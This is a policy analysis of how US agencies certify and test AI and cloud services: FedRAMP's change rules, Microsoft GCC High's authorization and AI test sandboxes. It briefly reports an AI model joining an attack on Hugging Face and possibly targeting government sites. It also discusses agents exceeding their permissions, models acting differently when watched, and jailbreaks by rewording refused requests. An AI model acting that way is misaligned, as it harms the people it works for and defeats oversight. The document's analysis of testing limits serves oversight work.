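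An agent that goes beyond its instructions is a partial exception. Say the clerk asks it to draft replies to some emails, and it sends them. The least-privilege control covers "processes acting on behalf of users", so it applies to software agents. If the agency has given the agent permission to draft but not to send, the system blocks the message and records the attempt. But if the agent has permission to send mail, which is likely if it sometimes needs to, the system lets the message through. The audit log will record that it was sent, and a reviewer who also knew what the clerk had asked for could spot the problem afterwards. The agency, rather than the provider, usually decides what an agent may do in its mailboxes, so even a flawless authorization package from the provider doesn't guarantee that the system would block the message.

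Security controls can also identify a person who misuses a model without stopping the model from helping. If an employee asks an assistant for a program that steals colleagues' passwords and the assistant writes it, malware scanners may recognise the program if it resembles a known one. Logs can link the request to the employee, who will have signed rules of behaviour and can be disciplined. No control requires the assistant to refuse such requests or anyone to measure how often it does.

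The Key Security Indicators don't fill these gaps. They restate security aims as outcomes, and the 2026 rules reduced the number of indicators. Reliably detecting any of the three failures takes behavioural tests. FedRAMP doesn't require these tests, but an agency can run them before it buys.

### How GPT-5.6 entered an authorized service

The GPT-5.6 models did not need a new certification to be added to ChatGPT Enterprise. Nextgov/FCW reported that they were available for government work weeks after one of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

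FedRAMP's rules for changes to a certified service allow this. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has the provider sort each significant change to its service into a category:

- A routine recurring change, such as an ordinary software patch, requires no notice.
- An adaptive change requires notice within 10 business days after the provider has finished it.
- A transformative change requires notice at least 30 business days before it starts, an update with final plans at least 10 business days before, and further notices afterwards.
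- A move to a different certification class requires a new assessment.

The examples of adaptive changes include "Adding models to existing approved AI services," provided this doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. So a provider can add a frontier model and tell its customers up to two weeks later. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to federal customers on 10 July. If it finished the change that day, a notice under these rules was due by 24 July.

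The 2026 version was still optional for existing services in July 2026 and becomes mandatory for them on 1 January 2027. The 2025 version was no stricter on this point, since it let providers make adaptive changes without consulting their agency customers, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*.

A notice must contain a short description of the change, the reason for it, its effect on customers, an analysis of its business or security impact, and the name of the person who approved it. For an adaptive change, the provider adds a summary of any new risks it has found. The provider could report that the new model is more likely to exceed its permissions, but no rule requires it to test for that. The provider also chooses which category the change belongs to, and FedRAMP can ask to see its records.

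An AI feature is transformative rather than adaptive if it affects federal customers' data in a different way, for example by training on it or passing it to another company's service. Connecting an unchanged model to an outside search tool could therefore require six weeks' notice, while replacing a cautious model with a reckless one would require none if the data stayed where it was. The rules don't mention retraining, so a provider that retrained a model and kept the same name might argue that this was a normal improvement under the routine category.

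The new model may not show up in the quarterly report either, because that report lists transformative changes. The report also lists incidents, but an attack launched from a company's own test environment, like the one on Hugging Face, may not count as an incident in the service that agencies use. In September OpenAI disclosed that its advanced models may have targeted government websites too (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*). Even if they did, the government's certification of OpenAI's product as secure could still be correct.

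Under a formal corrective action plan, FedRAMP can require a provider to delay changes or get approval for them in advance. ChatGPT still held its pilot certification in November.

The US government reviewed GPT-5.6 before its release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reported that it was the first American frontier model to become public through a new government access process. That review was separate from FedRAMP, whose change rules don't require providers to submit the results of any such review.

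FedRAMP's older rules required providers to request permission before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls this one of the largest historical incentives to build separate government versions of cloud services, and objects that companies needed "permission to improve their own service just because they have a government customer." Separate versions tend to lag behind, which can leave agencies waiting for a security fix that everyone else already has. FedRAMP says the new process still demands strict change management. Dropping the permission requirement is sensible for ordinary software, but a new frontier model can change what the product can do and tends to do while the servers, logins and data flows stay exactly the same.

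### An expert programme or a source of information

There is dispute over how much FedRAMP should find out for itself, even within its own field of security. OMB's July 2024 memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, calls for FedRAMP to be "an expert program" that can examine and verify cloud companies' security claims, and to assess complex architectures and encryption schemes. In 2026 GSA described a more modest role to ProPublica, saying that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide that for themselves.

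The two positions overlap more than they appear to in the quotations. M-24-15 describes FedRAMP's primary purpose as helping agencies choose cloud services with appropriate safeguards, and agencies have always signed their own authorizations. An expert could validate a provider's claims and still let the agency make the final decision. But under GSA's description, the test is whether the documentation is adequate, and a provider can thoroughly document a weak system. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memo, told ProPublica that after a security failure "the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to say they're just a paper-pusher."

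GSA's version works only if agencies use the information. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and the law encourages them to presume that the package is adequate. FedRAMP can then leave the judgement to the agency while the agency relies on FedRAMP's certification, so neither decides whether the service is secure enough. The problem is worse for a model's behaviour, because the agency doesn't receive the relevant information.

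### Staff and money

FedRAMP's resources fit the modest description better. Its budget fell from $22 million to $11 million in fiscal 2025, with $10 million allocated for 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025). The program lost about 50 people that year, leaving 20 in July 2025, and new hiring raised the total to 28 by September. Its director, Pete Waterman, was aiming for 43. ProPublica later put the number at roughly two dozen. At that size, FedRAMP has more than 25 certified services per employee (about 662 in total), counting employees who don't review anything.

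MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Launches Hiring Push as 2026 Rules Near Finalization* describes FedRAMP's plan to hire 15 more people for two-year terms, starting with four lead cloud security engineers. Two years is a short time to become the kind of expert M-24-15 describes, and each engineer will spend part of that term training the next group.

The programme was also without its director, Pete Waterman, for a few weeks in 2026. In a LinkedIn post that July, he called federal hiring "terribly broken" and criticized the way the preference for veterans can shut out other candidates. GSA put him on leave on 31 July and brought him back in late August, according to *FedRAMP Director Pete Waterman reinstated at GSA after weeks of leave* (Will, 2026). The dispute was about his remarks on veterans, not any product under review.

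### FedRAMP's case for 20x

Former employees told ProPublica that the programme is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. FedRAMP answers that the old system worked badly. Its *Propelling Change* (2026) argues that incremental fixes had helped but could not deliver the speed, clarity and scale that agencies and providers needed. Output rose sharply under 20x and other reforms, with FedRAMP completing 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and clearing its backlog. A slow review doesn't necessarily protect anyone either, since agencies used Microsoft's GCC High for years while FedRAMP's reviewers were still asking the company for documents.

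FedRAMP also claims the new evidence is better. Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's deputy administrator, said automated validation cuts the timeline from months to a few weeks and "delivers a deeper understanding" of companies' security choices. In November, FedRAMP responded to complaints about haste by saying that the first Class A certification had come more than 17 months after the launch of 20x. GSA says the programme now has stronger oversight and accountability than when GCC High arrived in 2020.

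The argument about evidence is the most convincing of these. Vendors under the Orange Book hired people to write documents that their developers never used. A daily measurement of the real system is harder to fake than those documents and more useful to the company. But the measurements still come from the provider. If a script leaves out half the accounts, it will report success every day until someone examines it, and FedRAMP has few people to do that. The number of certifications can't settle the dispute, because lower standards and efficient review would both increase it.

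The 20x method would suit a requirement on model behaviour better than Rev5 would. An indicator could, for instance, require the provider to run a standard test of how often an agent exceeds its permissions, and to report the result whenever it adds a model. FedRAMP would need people who understand such tests, and probably a wider mandate than security. It would also have to add a major requirement to rules it has promised to keep stable until the end of 2028.

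## How Microsoft's GCC High was authorized over its reviewers' doubts

On 26 December 2024, FedRAMP authorized Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), Microsoft's version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. FedRAMP's reviewers had asked for the same basic information for years without getting it, and they wrote in their final summary that they had a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." ProPublica reconstructed the case in March 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

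The history of GCC High shows in unusual detail what can happen when a reviewer has doubts about a product that a large supplier and its government customers want approved. GCC High is office software, so its history is not evidence about the alignment of any AI model.

### The Justice Department goes first

In 2011 the Obama administration's "Cloud First" policy required agencies to use cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective option existed. FedRAMP's small team could not keep up with the demand for reviews, so many agencies reviewed products themselves first.

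The Justice Department did this with GCC High. Some officials worried about who might see court and law enforcement records in the cloud, since the department required anyone helping run its IT systems to be a US citizen unless it granted a waiver. Its IT specialists believed GCC High could meet that requirement. An assessment firm hired by Microsoft examined the product, and the department did its own evaluation. Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. Her approval put it on FedRAMP's public Marketplace as "in process," where other agencies and contractors could see that the Justice Department had accepted it.

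The rules allowed agencies to use a product while FedRAMP reviewed it, and some agencies bypassed FedRAMP. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) surveyed 24 agencies and found that 15 did not always use the program. One had 90 cloud services that had not gone through it. GAO also found gaps in the four agencies' reviews it examined closely, such as security plans that didn't fully describe the controls. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that the program began examining new packages more strictly around this time. FedRAMP received GCC High's package in April 2020.

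### Why the reviewers wanted diagrams

The package lacked detailed data flow diagrams, which show each step data takes through a service and how the provider protects it along the way. FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data in transit so that anyone who intercepts it sees only scrambled text.

Suppose a prosecutor emails a witness's address to a colleague. The message might go from the prosecutor's laptop to a receiving server, then to a virus filter, to the server that holds the colleague's mailbox and to a backup. The filter can't inspect encrypted text, so the service has to decrypt the message there and encrypt it again before sending it on. If an engineer has set up the filter wrongly, the address travels the rest of the way unencrypted, and an intruder on that part of the network can copy it. Microsoft could truthfully say that its strategy was to encrypt data in transit and still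 have made this mistake. A reviewer can use a diagram of where encryption starts and stops to see which connections to check.

Microsoft said that producing such diagrams for all of GCC High's many services was too challenging. The reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. After several months, Microsoft sent a white paper on its encryption strategy that did not specify where along the route the data was encrypted and decrypted. Members of the FedRAMP team said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this detail. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had "found alternate ways to share that information."

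Microsoft may have had trouble drawing the diagrams because it had trouble tracing the data. It built its cloud on software that was in some cases decades old, and two people who had worked on its cloud services for federal customers said its engineers had struggled for years to map those services. One FedRAMP reviewer compared the system to a "pile of spaghetti pies." Microsoft rejects that description, saying that it runs an unusually broad platform, that untangling and isolating older systems is continuous work, and that its products meet federal requirements. But if the engineers couldn't map the system, the missing diagrams were a security problem in their own right, because a company that doesn't know where data goes can't be sure it is encrypted at every step.

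### Three years of requests, then a refusal

Microsoft repeatedly met with FedRAMP and returned months later with material that FedRAMP considered incomplete or irrelevant. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the level of detail it wanted, but the reviewers never moved on to services beyond Exchange Online.

In late 2020 the government discovered that Russian hackers had broken into the systems of several agencies, including the Justice Department. The hackers got in through SolarWinds software and then exploited a long-standing weakness in a Microsoft product. Former members of the FedRAMP team said the breach made no visible difference to the talks.

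The Chinese email breach of 2023 did make a difference. It hit GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had already authorized. Senator Ron Wyden asked federal authorities to examine why the outside audits required for FedRAMP had not uncovered what he called Microsoft's negligence. Chris DeRusha, the White House's chief information security officer, called Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director. Conrad told ProPublica that after the call he believed he had to hold Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else and that the White House would support him. He also understood that FedRAMP would face political criticism if hackers got into any service it had authorized. DeRusha confirmed this account.

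In October 2023 Conrad told Microsoft that FedRAMP was ending the review and that the company would have to start again if it wanted an authorization. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions but still lacked the diagrams. Those hours amount to about 12 working weeks for one person, spread over three and a half years, so waiting probably accounted for much of the delay.

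Another reviewer gave Justice Department officials a further reason for the decision. The team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside one of the system's "black boxes," so it could not safely assume that the parts it hadn't seen were fine.

### The customer sides with the supplier

Microsoft was angry because starting again would signal to customers that something was wrong with the product. Its liaison with FedRAMP, the former Army official John Bergin, sought support from government leaders. A Justice Department official, speaking anonymously, said Bergin urged the department to "throw around our weight."

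The parties met at GSA's headquarters that December. Rogers, by then the Justice Department's chief information officer, sat next to Bergin and across from Conrad. According to the minutes, Bergin interrupted a reviewer's presentation to say that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. Two attendees said Rogers backed him and criticized FedRAMP's work.

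Bergin doesn't dispute this account. He told ProPublica that evaluating products was the job of the assessors, whom FedRAMP approved, and that if FedRAMP didn't believe their answers, it should have taken the matter up with them. Microsoft, which now employs Rogers, said on her behalf that FedRAMP's approach "was misguided and improperly dismissed" her department's extensive evaluations, and that she stands by the rigour of the department's work.

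Their position has some appeal, because FedRAMP exists to spare agencies from repeating each other's reviews. But the Justice Department was accepting the risk to its own records, while FedRAMP was being asked to vouch for the product to every agency. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), OMB's memorandum M-24-15, made this division explicit the following July. Under the memorandum, agencies decide what risk is acceptable for themselves, and FedRAMP's director decides what risk is acceptable in anything called a FedRAMP authorization.

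Meanwhile, more organizations had gained an interest in approval. Other agencies had adopted GCC High after the Justice Department did. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as a product that met them. Once the review stalled, some contractors feared they were breaking the rules and could lose their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask what was going on.

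Rogers also kept pressing FedRAMP to "get this thing over the line," according to former GSA and FedRAMP employees. Eric Mill, then GSA's executive director for cloud strategy, told ProPublica that staff and contractors thought she was unwilling to pressure Microsoft.

### The second review

In the summer of 2024, GSA appointed Pete Waterman as FedRAMP's first permanent director in three years, according to GovCIO Media's *FedRAMP Has a New Director Amid Policy Update*. Within about a month, he restarted the review with a new team. The team stopped arguing over diagrams and asked Microsoft for other evidence, but its leader soon complained about "getting stiff-armed."

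The review team got through only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and the meeting and chat service Teams. In those two, it found problems it called "fundamental" to managing risk, including how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It also said poor documentation made it harder for anyone to reach an informed decision about the risk. Microsoft says FedRAMP never sent it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said such language would normally go with a rejection.

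The team recommended approval anyway. It wrote in its summary that refusing an authorization "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H," and that an authorization with conditions for continued oversight was a "better value." FedRAMP attached a cover report in which it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks, and advised agencies to study the package carefully and take questions to Microsoft.

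Microsoft disputes ProPublica's account. Lorimer (2026), in *Built on Trust*, published the same day as the investigation, calls the reporting "flawed" and says the product passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, assessors and FedRAMP. Lorimer, a Microsoft vice president responsible for Office 365 engineering, says repeated exchanges with reviewers are normal for a service of this size. The authorization came with a plan of action and milestones, a standard document committing the provider to fix remaining problems by set dates.

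He is right that such plans are routine. Calling the review "comprehensive" is harder to justify when the FedRAMP team examined two services, unless he is mainly counting the work of the Justice Department and the assessors. The plans also cover only problems that someone has found, so they can't set Microsoft a deadline for encrypting a connection that no reviewer has seen.

### Was conditional approval the right decision?

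Refusing to authorize GCC High would have had drawbacks. The Justice and Energy Departments and much of the defence industry now rely on it. Replacing a department's email system is expensive and technically difficult, and the Justice Department considered GCC High an improvement on the old government-run data centres. If FedRAMP had refused, agencies would probably have kept using GCC High for some time, but without the oversight conditions that FedRAMP obtained by authorizing it. Microsoft told ProPublica that it has met those conditions.

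This argument applies to agencies that were already using the product. The authorization also opened it to agencies that weren't, which could easily have chosen something else. Young explains that an agency can overcome the legal presumption that an authorized package is adequate if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient." So although FedRAMP advised agencies in its cover report to be careful, they were legally required to trust the assessment unless they could justify doing otherwise. A small agency with few security specialists would probably have trusted it.

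Conditions on an authorization also work only if someone checks that they are met. FedRAMP lost much of its staff and budget within months of the authorization, which weakened the case for approving first and supervising later.

In 2025 Justice Department officials learned that Microsoft had been using engineers based in China to service the department's cloud systems, including GCC High, despite the department's citizenship rule. ProPublica had exposed the practice, in which US-based "digital escorts" supervised foreign engineers who often had far greater technical skill. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told department officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice on government systems. FedRAMP's reviewers had been right to suspect that there was more they didn't know, but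 the data flow diagrams they wanted might not have revealed the use of foreign engineers, because such diagrams show where information travels rather than who maintains the servers.

### What the evidence says about each cause

The best-supported explanation for the authorization is that agencies were using GCC High before FedRAMP approved it. FedRAMP's summary gives the effect on existing users as a reason for approval, and former reviewers said they felt they had little choice. A refusal in 2020 would have inconvenienced mainly the Justice Department, but by 2024 it would have affected several agencies and many defence contractors. Microsoft therefore gained from delay, whether or not it meant to cause any, because the longer the review took, the more customers a refusal could harm.

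The Justice Department also had a well-documented stake in the outcome. Rogers had won praise for modernizing the department's IT, and if hackers had got into GCC High before FedRAMP authorized it, she would have been the official responsible for approving it. The minutes and several witnesses show that her department lobbied for approval, but not how much difference the lobbying made. Conrad did not give way in December 2023, and FedRAMP restarted the review only after a change of director. The reason given in the summary was disruption to agencies, although the Justice Department was the most prominent of them.

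The evidence about the assessors is more contested. Microsoft paid two firms, Coalfire and then Kratos, to assess GCC High. FedRAMP had long recognized that an assessor may lose a client by writing a damaging report, so it encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers privately about problems they were unwilling to raise with clients or put in an official report. A former reviewer said both firms did so in 2020, "readily" admitting that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment.

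Kratos nevertheless recommended the product. The company "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve something it couldn't fully vet, says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and describes its talks with FedRAMP as ordinary collaboration. Coalfire declined to comment. Microsoft says it knows of no back channel and that its openness made one unnecessary. GSA denies that the payment system creates "an inherent conflict of interest" for professional auditors, and says assessors should report problems formally so the provider can fix them.

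If the former reviewer's account is accurate, the back channel gave FedRAMP a warning it might not otherwise have received, but left the official record more favourable than the assessors' real opinion. This became a practical problem in December 2023, when Bergin cited the completed assessment as a reason for FedRAMP to stop asking questions. Doubts shared in private do little to rebut a favourable written report, especially when the firm that wrote it stands by it.

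FedRAMP had some power over the assessors. It put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its staff extra training. Microsoft had replaced Coalfire with Kratos by then, but there is no public evidence that Coalfire's doubts were the reason.

Even an assessor with no conflict of interest sees mostly what the provider shows it. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. It accuses her of hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself. There is no public sign of a similar case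 against anyone involved with GCC High.

Microsoft's preferred explanation is that FedRAMP had no agreed format for the diagrams. Bergin called the requests a "rock fetching exercise," in which the reviewers rejected whatever the company brought them. He conceded that Microsoft was "maybe incompetent in how we drew drawings" but blamed the lack of any standard to follow. GAO's 2019 finding that FedRAMP's guidance on requirements and responsibilities was not always clear partly supports him. But FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, and other large providers supplied the information. The strongest evidence against his explanation is the second review, which set the diagrams aside, accepted other kinds of evidence, and still ended in a lack of confidence. A clearer format would have saved everyone time, but it probably would not have changed the reviewers' opinion.

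Tired or overstretched staff may also have contributed, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial. FedRAMP was small and had a backlog, and an interim director ran it during the decisive part of the first review. The second team reached its conclusion after examining only two services. Still, the summary justified approval by the effect on agencies, not by the reviewers' workload. The deep staff cuts of 2025 can't have caused the authorization because they came after it.

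Two senior Justice Department officials, Rogers and Lisa Monaco, joined Microsoft in 2025. As deputy attorney general, Monaco had announced a campaign in 2021 against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. She became Microsoft's president of global affairs. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between Rogers's hiring and her decisions on GCC High, that both hirings followed the ethics rules, and that Monaco does no work on federal contracts.

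The hirings came after the authorization, and ProPublica found no offer or promise made before it. But the order of events doesn't rule out influence, because officials who hope to work for a supplier may go easy on it without a promise. Rogers, however, had already staked her reputation on the product, which was enough of a motive without a future job. Monaco has no documented role in the authorization.

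Party politics explains little of this. The Justice Department adopted GCC High under the first Trump administration, but the lobbying and the authorization came under Biden, whose White House had encouraged FedRAMP to stand firm. The pressure to approve came mainly from the supplier and from officials whose departments depended on the product. The second Trump administration then cut FedRAMP's staff while the program pursued authorizations at a record pace. Dudley, who reported the story for ProPublica, writes that Trump's officials now promote AI in nearly the same language that Obama's used for the cloud.

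### What carries over to AI models

Agencies can still commit to a product before FedRAMP has finished reviewing it. In July 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified that a cloud company can win a contract without an existing FedRAMP certification (Edwards 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). The policy sensibly avoids shutting out newer competitors, but it also means that a department may have chosen a supplier, and told its staff to expect the product, before the security review begins.

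FedRAMP's faster 20x process should help with this, since an installed base has less time to grow during a review of a few weeks than during one of nearly five years. It would help less with a test of model behaviour. ChatGPT already had very many government users when OpenAI added GPT-5.6, so a reviewer who wanted to block the new model would have faced an installed base from the first day. Refusing a new model is less disruptive than refusing a whole office suite, though, because staff can go on using the previous model as long as the supplier keeps it running.

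Slow repairs would also be a problem for an AI service. Waterman said in July 2026 that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Slow repair was among the problems his team had found in GCC High before FedRAMP authorized it. He may have become stricter since, or the rule may be easier to apply to a company before agencies depend on its product.

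An agency that has publicly backed an AI product has the same reason to defend it as the Justice Department had to defend GCC High. The Department of Agriculture, for example, is sponsoring Grok for a High authorization. Providers don't need a sponsor under 20x, which removes one source of this pressure, but agencies that use a product will still want it approved. The assessors' conflict of interest also remains in FedRAMP's security reviews. FedRAMP has no check on model behaviour yet, but the same conflict would arise if the government created one and let developers choose and pay the testers.

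The dispute over what form the evidence should take would be worse for AI. FedRAMP's reviewers could say they were asking Microsoft only for what they had asked of other providers, and could point to Amazon and Google as proof that it was possible. There is no accepted diagram showing that a model will stay within its instructions, so an AI developer that complained of having no standard to meet would have a stronger case than Bergin did.

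A reviewer of an AI model depends less on the supplier's documents than FedRAMP's team did. The team could not trace an email through Microsoft's data centres unless Microsoft showed them the route. Anyone with an account can give a model a thousand tasks and count how often it goes beyond its instructions, although the count is informative only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

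## Testing models in a government sandbox before purchase

Before GSA offers a model on USAi, its platform for trying out products from several companies, its testers ask the model questions and record the answers. FedRAMP has no similar step, so USAi's testing is more likely to uncover an alignment problem, although GSA built the platform mainly to help agencies adopt AI.

### How a model gets onto USAi

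A model goes through three evaluations before GSA makes it available, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). The safety evaluation includes checks for hate speech, and the performance evaluation measures how well the model answers questions. In the third, red-teaming, testers try to make the model fail, for instance by rewording a request it has refused until it complies. USAi has its own safety teams, which take suggestions from other agencies.

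Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the approval step in an August 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA approves "families" of related models that pass its sets of test questions. For example, it planned to evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, then ask a safety board whether the family's behaviour met its standards. Testers run a model first without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one, which presumably encourages bad behaviour.

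GSA has said little about its test questions. Its public code repository includes a red-teaming tool called ViolentUTF, and a guide in a related project covers harms such as toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not answer when FedScoop asked whether it was testing models for misinformation and whether it used other red-teaming tools.

Whitman's talk of "passing" implies that a model can fail, but GSA's public descriptions don't include a pass mark, such as how many questions a model must answer or how many bad answers it may give. GSA may have an unpublished pass mark, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether GSA changed it when a popular model fell short. The safety board could overrule the pass mark in any case.

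After models are admitted, USAi shows users which ones have the highest and lowest bias scores. This ranking helps users choose between models, but the model with the lowest score could still be too biased for the job.

The evaluations also seem to suit chatbots better than agents. Whitman says GSA uses or plans to use "agentic workflows," in which a model carries out a chain of tasks to support contracting officers. In describing its testing, GSA doesn't mention checking whether an agent stays within its permissions, though the red-teaming may cover this.

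### What admission means for a purchase

Agencies do not have to follow USAi's selection of models when they buy. GSA launched the platform as a place to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions." David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said that agencies must vet what comes out of the market and decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. They can also skip USAi altogether. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as separate offerings under OneGov. GSA also agreed a OneGov price for Grok, which was not among the models on USAi in September 2025.

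Admission to USAi may matter more as agencies come to depend on it. In 2025 Whitman did not expect agencies to use the platform in the long term, but by October 2026 GSA was charging for it and moving from small pilots to "operational use," in the words of an official Bracken quotes. If an agency's staff do their daily work on USAi, they will find it harder to use a model that GSA leaves out. GSA also has a reason to admit the models that paying customers ask for.

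The Pentagon has its own platform, GenAI.mil. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes the platform's expansion and an agreement with eight vendors to bring AI into classified settings, and interprets both as the department using AI across the whole organization. GovWin welcomes the number of vendors as a protection against lock-in. Little is public about the tests a model must pass to get onto GenAI.mil. The platform appears mainly to deliver AI tools to staff, whereas USAi began as a place to try them before buying.

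### What CAISI tests, and for whom

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announces a memorandum of understanding between GSA and CAISI, the government's specialist AI testing body. CAISI helps GSA develop ways to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality" in the real work of USAi's users. The two will also produce guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. According to GSA's announcement, CAISI will advise on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Neither announcement mentions alignment, sets a pass mark or makes any purchase depend on a result.

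CAISI's own evaluations mostly serve national security. They grew out of agreements that gave its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, access to major OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government can take part (NIST, 2026). Some agencies may therefore learn about a model's weaknesses, but the agreements are between CAISI and the developers and do not regulate what agencies buy.

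A second testing process began in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security officials build a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they go to the first outside partners. Participation is voluntary, and Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements.

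The government can still influence a release without that power. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and initially limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. But the request concerned the release date, not federal purchases, and Nextgov/FCW reported in early August that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models.

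The White House finished the detailed framework for these tests in August. It covers models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). More than a month later, the White House had not published it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

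The hacking threshold measures a model's ability to hack, not its alignment. A model that hacks very well would reach it even if it did only what its users legitimately asked, and a model that regularly lied to its users would stay below it if it were weak at hacking.

The Federation of American Scientists article objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. This would avoid the conflict of interest that FedRAMP's assessors have. The article concedes that the checks would take extra time and resources.

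CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, came closer to testing behaviour in October with DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. The approximately 30 frontier models that Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale found no tendency for models to answer less often when they rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit, though it had expected one. Even when a model recognized that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered.

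An agency could use results like these to compare assistants. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government has to make the policy decisions itself. There is no sign that it has tied a purchase to a DualChem score. Agencies may not always see the evidence. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) concerned reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

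### What a clean test result can prove

Even if GSA asked a model 3,000 questions and got no bad answers, the model could still fail often enough to cause trouble across the government.

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one question, and assume that the trials are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

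(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million prompts. The model's true failure rate may well be much lower, but a model with a 0.1% failure rate would still complete 3,000 trials without a failure about once in 20 attempts.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million prompts that the result still allows |
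|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a million government employees each sent ChatGPT ten prompts in a working day, a 0.1% failure rate would produce 10,000 failures. An agency might accept that rate for clumsy summaries but not for deleted records.

A single failure in the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1,600 per million. The supplier might then correct the fault and ask to be tested on the same questions again. A clean second run would not return the bound to 1,000, because the supplier would have adjusted the model to those questions.

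Even these figures are too optimistic for real use, because they assume the test questions are a random sample of what users will ask. Suppose 1% of real prompts ask the model to do a long task with access to files, the model fails on 5% of those, and the test included no prompts of that kind. The model could pass every test question and still fail 500 times in a million real prompts.

The trials are rarely independent, either. Testers often write a question and then reword it many times, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others. With m versions of each question and a correlation r between their results, n trials are worth roughly

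n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. If the 3,000 trials were 100 questions in 30 versions each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 194. The upper bound would then be about 1.5% instead of 0.1%.

The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the reviewer or grading software catches every bad answer. If half are missed at random, the bound doubles. Misses are likely when the bad answer is a plausible falsehood about a benefits rule, because the reviewer has to know the rule to catch it.

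Some users look for failures on purpose. If a safeguard fails at random in 1% of attempts, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. A determined user will do better, because they can use each refusal as a hint about what to try next.

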